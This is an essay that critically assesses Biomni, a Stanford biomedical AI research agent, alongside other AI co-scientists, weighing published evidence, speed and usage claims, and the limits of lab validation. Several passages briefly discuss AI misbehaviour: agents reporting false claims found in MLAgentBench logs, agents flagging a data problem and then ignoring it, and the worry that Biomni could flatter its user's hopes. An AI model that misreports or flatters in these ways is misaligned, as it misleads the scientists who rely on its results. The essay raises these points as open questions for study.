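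A scientist then followed one of Biomni's protocols exactly to insert a guide into a plasmid for editing the human gene B2M. Bacterial colonies grew by the next day, and the two that the scientist sequenced both had the correct insertion. This is stronger evidence than another multiple-choice score, since a wrong protocol would probably have failed. But it was one fairly routine job with no comparison group, and scientists can check fairly quickly whether cloning has worked, which they can't do for many biological hypotheses.

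### From preprint to *Science*

The *Science* version, published in July 2026, has a larger evaluation than the preprint. According to epocrates' *Stanford open-source AI agent runs biomedical lab research* (2026), it covers more than 400 research tasks, presumably counting individual test cases, and five case studies instead of three. Biomni matched senior scientists on rare-disease diagnosis, finding disease-causing genes and drug repurposing. On these three tasks, the preprint had mainly compared Biomni with other software. The new case studies include improving a protein's stability and connecting Biomni to laboratory instruments. The paper describes the work on protein design and laboratory automation as preliminary, and the cloning experiment as a single demonstration.

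The counts of tools and databases are essentially the same as in the preprint. At launch, however, Refractor found different counts on the live website, which listed 82 tools, 108 packages and 68 databases. A laboratory using the current product may therefore be using a slightly different system from the one in the paper.

In the preprint, Huang and colleagues write that Biomni struggles with nuanced clinical judgment, new kinds of experimental reasoning, inventing methods of analysis and "deep biological thinking". This is compatible with its strong results on rare diseases, because the diagnosis task supplies the patient's symptoms and a list of candidate genes, whereas a doctor must first decide what to look for. They also acknowledge that Biomni remains untested in whole areas of biomedicine, and that they may have missed useful older methods by mining only recent papers. When the *Science*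 paper was published, Biomni could still not do most physical experiments.

### Does Biomni use POPPER's error control?

Biomni apparently does not use POPPER. Neither the Biomni preprint nor the accounts of the *Science* version by Stanford HAI and epocrates mention POPPER or e-values, even though three of the preprint's authors had worked on POPPER. The preprint describes people checking Biomni's code and logs by hand to see whether its findings reflected the data. The DeepLearning.AI article describes another check, in which a second copy of the language model evaluates each intermediate result and can make the agent repeat a step. Both checks can catch mistakes, but neither limits the rate of false findings to a chosen level.

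In one of the preprint's case studies, a scientist gave Biomni data from about 336,000 cell nuclei from developing human skeletons, along with detailed instructions, and asked which genes control skeletal development. In just over five hours, Biomni recovered some known relationships and highlighted three genes as unexpected regulators. A figure caption describes all three as having no previous association with skeletal development, but the main text calls one of them, PBX1, a well-established skeletal regulator. The other two may be real leads, but they stood out from a search through more than 500 groups of genes, and the preprint reports no experiment to confirm them.

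POPPER could in principle test such leads, as long as it didn't use the same data that suggested them. Otherwise a scientist has to check them, and the company's own *Evaluating AI Agents in Biology* acknowledges that this takes enough expertise to notice mistakes such as an unsuitable statistical test.

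## 2025 to 2026: Leskovec's case for AI co-scientists

Leskovec's public remarks about research agents mostly concern Biomni. He argues that agents need proper tools and that tedious work holds biomedicine back more than a lack of ideas does. He says Biomni can do this work in minutes while keeping a full record, and can bring expertise to laboratories that lack it. Because he co-founded the company that sells Biomni, each of these claims needs evidence beyond his own statements.

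### Carpenters and tools

Leskovec compares an AI agent to a carpenter. "A carpenter without tools is just a carpenter who can talk," he told Stanford Report. Biomni gives agents tools to work with. He told AACR that when scientists use AI to write their own research software, getting the apps to work and switching between programs is "automated suffering", because good tools already exist.

The comparison explains why Biomni beats a chatbot, but general coding agents can also install software and query databases. In the preprint, Biomni's average lead over the coding agent was much smaller than its lead over a plain language model, and its specialized tools probably account for only part of that smaller lead. Huang and colleagues report that Biomni used an average of zero to four of its 150 specialized tools per task, depending on the kind of task, along with one to eight ordinary software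 packages. To label cell types, for example, it relied heavily on standard code libraries that any agent could install.

General agents may also be catching up. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, notes that early agents depended on custom-built programs that often did not transfer to newer models. Scientists can now write "skills", often simple text files that tell an agent how to do a particular job. A laboratory could use these to give a general agent some of the know-how built into Biomni. Biomni would still save the laboratory from having to choose and test the tools. Someone would have to run Biomni and a general agent on the same current model to find out how much that helps today.

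### Mechanics or validation?

"The hurdle in biomedical science is not intelligence or ideas; it is mechanics," Leskovec told Stanford Report. By mechanics he means laborious work such as reading papers, combining datasets and writing code, which can take weeks or months before a scientist has a hypothesis. The preprint similarly argues that a lot of biomedical data goes unused because there are too few experts to analyze it.

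Google DeepMind agrees that most scientists have plenty of ideas and that agents can take over much of the routine work. But the essay places the main obstacle later, at validation, the slow and costly testing of whether an idea is true. Zitnik and her co-authors take a similar view in their August 2026 preprint. In mathematics, they write, a computer can often check a candidate solution at almost no cost, whereas in biomedicine each test is "slow, costly, and partially informative".

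Suppose a project needs four weeks at a computer and twelve weeks in the laboratory. An agent that cuts the computer work to an hour shortens the project from sixteen weeks to about twelve, and a faster agent would save little more time. If the agent also produces ten hypotheses instead of one, testing them would take 120 weeks of laboratory work unless someone can tell which nine to drop. Automated laboratories could help, but cells still need time to grow, as noted in the DeepMind essay.

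So Leskovec's claim is most convincing for projects that mainly analyze existing data, and least convincing for projects like drug development. Faster analysis could still speed up laboratory work if it helped scientists choose better experiments, but then ideas would matter more than he suggests.

In one of DeepMind's own examples, Stanford researcher Gary Peltz looked for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. He chose two drugs, and Co-Scientist, DeepMind's research agent, chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked fibrosis and promoted regeneration. If that difference is real, Peltz needed better ideas as well as a faster way to carry out the research. But it may be due to chance, since a random choice of three of the five drugs would include both successful ones 30% of the time.

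### Hypotheses that reached the laboratory

Several other agents have produced hypotheses or designs that scientists then tested in a wet lab. Moran (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents get ready to take on the scientific method*, reported on two of them, Co-Scientist and Robin, which appeared in *Nature* on 19 May. Robin is from the research organization FutureHouse. The Virtual Lab, James Zou's team of agents at Stanford, is an earlier case.

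| System | What people contributed | What the laboratory tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual Lab | The problem, about 1% of the discussion, and the experiments | 92 nanobodies, small proteins designed to bind to the virus that causes COVID-19 | Two improved on earlier designs |
| Co-Scientist | Expert selection of the most promising hypotheses, and the experiments | Five existing drugs against acute myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer | Three were active against the cancer cells |
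| Robin | Expert judgment of which hypotheses were feasible, and the experiments | A candidate drug for dry age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease | It increased phagocytosis, in which cells engulf debris, as predicted |
| Biomni | The task and the experiment | One cloning protocol | It worked |

The 1% figure for the Virtual Lab understates the importance of its human members, because one sentence that sets the goal can matter more than pages of later discussion. Two improvements out of 92 may be a good result when a laboratory can test many proteins at once, but that success rate would be far too low if every test were a clinical trial.

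Co-Scientist's three out of five is a joint result of the agent and the experts, because the experts chose which hypotheses to pursue. Clinical Laboratory International reports that the system nominated one leukemia candidate, KIRA6, without additional human input. To measure what the agent added, the laboratory would also have to test drugs that experts had picked without it. All the drug results come from cells in a laboratory, and many drugs that work in cells fail in patients.

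Biomni's cloning experiment tested whether its instructions worked, not whether a new biological hypothesis was correct, so the other three systems have stronger evidence on this point. The same trade publication quotes Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine, who sees Co-Scientist and Robin as signs of "a laboratory discovery cycle with AI involved in every step". Zitnik and her co-authors are more reserved. They acknowledge that laboratories have confirmed several agents' findings, but say the evidence for the full loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is still often anecdotal.

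Some of an AI co-scientist's findings can be checked without a new experiment. The microbiologist José Penadés gave Co-Scientist a problem about how bacteria spread antibiotic resistance. His team had spent most of a decade solving it but had not yet published the answer. According to Google DeepMind, the agent ranked the team's answer first among five within two days. In *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery*, Roberts, Abrams and colleagues (2026) checked a model against data it had not seen. Their agent, OpenScientist, built the model to predict survival from blood proteins, and it also worked on this separate group of patients. These checks are much cheaper than experiments, but they only work when somebody already has the answer.

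### Forty minutes and sixty hours

Leskovec's main example of Biomni's speed is its analysis of data that a user uploaded from wearable glucose monitors. According to Stanford Report, Biomni took 40 minutes to clean and combine the files, plot the data and find patterns linking food intake with body temperature. Leskovec estimates a person would have needed 60 hours or more, which would make Biomni at least 90 times as fast.

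This is an estimate, not a timed comparison, and the article does not explain how he reached it. Other developers make similar estimates. Robin's developers said it did more than 300 hours of work in under two hours, according to AACR. POPPER's user study timed people and found the agent 9.7 times as fast. The task was different, so the result doesn't refute the figure of 90, but it shows that a measured speedup can be large and still far below the estimates.

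The 40 minutes also cover only Biomni's part of the work. If a scientist then spent eight hours checking the analysis, the whole job would take almost nine hours and the speedup would fall to about sevenfold, which would still be very useful.

The preprint gives the most detail on what Biomni found, though it may describe a different run. Huang and colleagues describe 458 files from 30 participants, although their methods section says 485. The monitors also recorded skin temperature. Biomni used spikes in glucose to infer when people had eaten, compared temperatures before and after, and reported an average rise of 2.19°C. The median was 1.10°C, and the values ranged from −0.11°C to 15.56°C.

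A rise of 15.56°C is not a plausible response to a meal. Skin can warm that much when someone comes in from the cold, as can a sensor when someone puts it on. A few such values would also explain why the average is twice the median. Glucose can spike without a meal, such as during hard exercise, so some of the "meals" may not have been meals.

Scientists already knew that digesting food produces heat. Huang and colleagues also suggest that people differ in how quickly and strongly they respond, which they interpret as a sign of different metabolic types. But clothing, room temperature and time of day could produce the same pattern. A better test would record meals and compare each person's temperature at the same hour with and without food, in a room at a constant temperature. The preprint reports no such comparison.

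The same scientist also gave Biomni 227 nights of sleep data from ten people. It found that sleep efficiency peaked on Wednesdays and declined on Sundays, and the preprint suggests that people may be worrying about Monday. With only about 32 nights for each day of the week, this could easily be chance, since random variation alone would make some days look better than others.

All of these are reasonable hypotheses to follow up, which is what the user wanted, but they are unconfirmed, and the 60 hours in Leskovec's estimate would not have confirmed them either. Kim (2026), in *An AI tool for prioritizing candidate biomarkers from wearable sensor data*, introduces a similar system from Google and argues that the hard part is now turning wearable signals into something reliable, rather than collecting the data.

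### What a complete log can show

Leskovec told Stanford HAI that a task given to Biomni becomes a "fully documented and auditable" digital conversation. Scientists therefore no longer need to worry about losing the history of their work in notebooks and spreadsheets. Biomni's developers also argue that this makes science more rigorous and reproducible.

The argument for reproducibility is good. In the skeletal study, for example, Biomni saved its code, figures and logs in an organized folder. Another scientist could run the same code on the same data and should get much the same result. (Typing the same request into Biomni again might not, because the language model could choose different steps.)

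Rigor is harder, because a mistaken analysis can still be reproducible. Anyone who reran the wearable analysis would get the same average of 2.19°C but still wouldn't know whether food had caused the rise. Phylo acknowledges that it takes an expert in the field to notice a confounded comparison like this.

Agents can even record a warning sign and then ignore it. The blog post *Five things (July 2, 2026)* (2026) discusses a biology benchmark whose developers found "a consistent gap between noticing and acting". The agents flagged a problem in the data but still chose a statistical method that the problem ruled out. POPPER's checker similarly approved the GRAP2 test despite its own warning.

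A log makes such errors easier to find. Huang and colleagues found the false claims in MLAgentBench by reading the agents' logs, and a reader of Biomni's log could count how many patterns the agent tried before it reported one. But checking the log takes expertise and uses up some of the time that Biomni saved.

### Expertise for laboratories that lack it

Leskovec told AACR that cutting-edge science needs a critical mass of experts, which "very few places on the planet" have. He argues that agents like Biomni "democratize that expertise" by making it available to laboratories everywhere.

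This is probably his most appealing argument. A biologist who can't program, in a department with no statistician, could now use an agent to analyze data that would otherwise go unused. Google DeepMind likewise suggests that agents, if cheap enough to run, could particularly benefit smaller and poorer countries.

But scientists without expert colleagues are also the least able to catch an agent's mistakes. Expertise also helps at the start of a task. Refractor reports that Biomni still needs clear, structured prompts for complex, multi-step work, and AACR says much the same of Finch, the part of Robin that analyzes data. Agents can't supply equipment or cell lines either, so the gap between rich and poor institutions might narrow for data analysis but remain wide for experiments.

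Researchers could test Leskovec's claim fairly easily by giving the same problems to scientists at well-staffed and isolated laboratories, with and without Biomni, and counting both the analyses they finish and the errors in their final conclusions.

### Would Biomni flatter its user?

Biomni's developers designed it to adapt to a scientist's interests and way of working, which raises the worry that it could praise bad ideas to please the scientist. Leskovec told AACR that he did not expect this, because "the agent is goal-driven". For example, he doubted that Biomni would always choose single-cell sequencing just because a scientist often used it.

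That example covers only part of the problem, getting stuck in a user's habits. A sycophantic agent might choose a suitable method and then interpret an ambiguous result the way the user hopes. Having a goal doesn't prevent this if the goal is to satisfy the user. Someone who asks for interesting and plausible hypotheses will probably be happier with five weak ones than with a report that the data contain nothing interesting.

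Leskovec was stating an expectation, not an experimental result. One could test it by giving Biomni the same data twice, once from a user who expects a gene to matter and once from a user who expects it not to. It would be a problem if the agent's conclusions changed with the user's expectation. Biomni may also adapt less than its developers intended, since users have reported problems with its memory between sessions.

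### "Autonomous" and "co-scientist"

The abstract of the *Science* paper, as quoted by Refractor, states that Biomni "autonomously executes diverse research tasks", but it also describes a future with AI "augmenting human scientists". In interviews, Leskovec prefers to describe AI as helping scientists, and he called Biomni "a real partner in biomedical research" when he spoke to Stanford HAI.

Kexin Huang has gone further than Leskovec, saying that choosing a research direction "always will" take human judgment. But their Stanford colleague Zou told Stanford Report that an agent is already the lead researcher on some projects. He said the agent comes up with the idea, analyzes the data and writes the paper mostly autonomously, with some human supervision.

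A Scripps guide to AI tools calls Biomni "semi-autonomous", which seems accurate, since users can review its plan, inspect the tools it uses and step in at any time. The guide notes that Biomni's code runs with system privileges by default. Laboratories that install the open-source version should run it on an isolated machine, because a bad command could delete or change files before anyone could step in.

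Users can intervene while Biomni works, but few will watch every step of a five-hour run, and the second copy of the language model that checks its work may share the first copy's blind spots. Huang and colleagues write that Biomni did the entire wearable analysis without a human extracting or curating the insights. That is how it could finish so quickly, but it also means that nobody was checking for a 15-degree rise in skin temperature along the way. Closer supervision makes Biomni's results more trustworthy but reduces the time it saves.

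### How many people use Biomni?

Three usage figures for Biomni circulated in July 2026. Stanford Report says that more than 10,000 laboratories in academia and industry use a prototype of Biomni, making it the most widely used AI co-scientist in biomedicine. In Ling Xin's *Meet Biomni* (South China Morning Post, 2026), Leskovec says that "over 10,000 scientists" use it for "everyday tasks". Stanford HAI says that more than 15,000 scientists gave Biomni 100,000 workflows in its first nine months as an open-source project.

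The figures could all be true if they cover different periods or count users differently. But a laboratory usually has several scientists, so "10,000 laboratories" is a much bigger claim than "10,000 scientists", and someone may have confused the two. All three figures come from Leskovec or his university.

Stanford HAI's figures work out to an average of about seven workflows per scientist over nine months, or less than one a month. Some people presumably used Biomni every day, but the typical user seems to have tried it a few times.

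Even so, 100,000 workflows is a lot for academic software, and it shows that many biologists wanted this kind of help, though not that the answers were right. People may keep using an agent because it is fast and its reports are persuasive, and a user who can't spot a confounded comparison has no reason to complain about one. It would be more informative to have independent experts check the analyses in a random sample of the workflows, and to find out which of the hypotheses in that sample were later supported by experiments.
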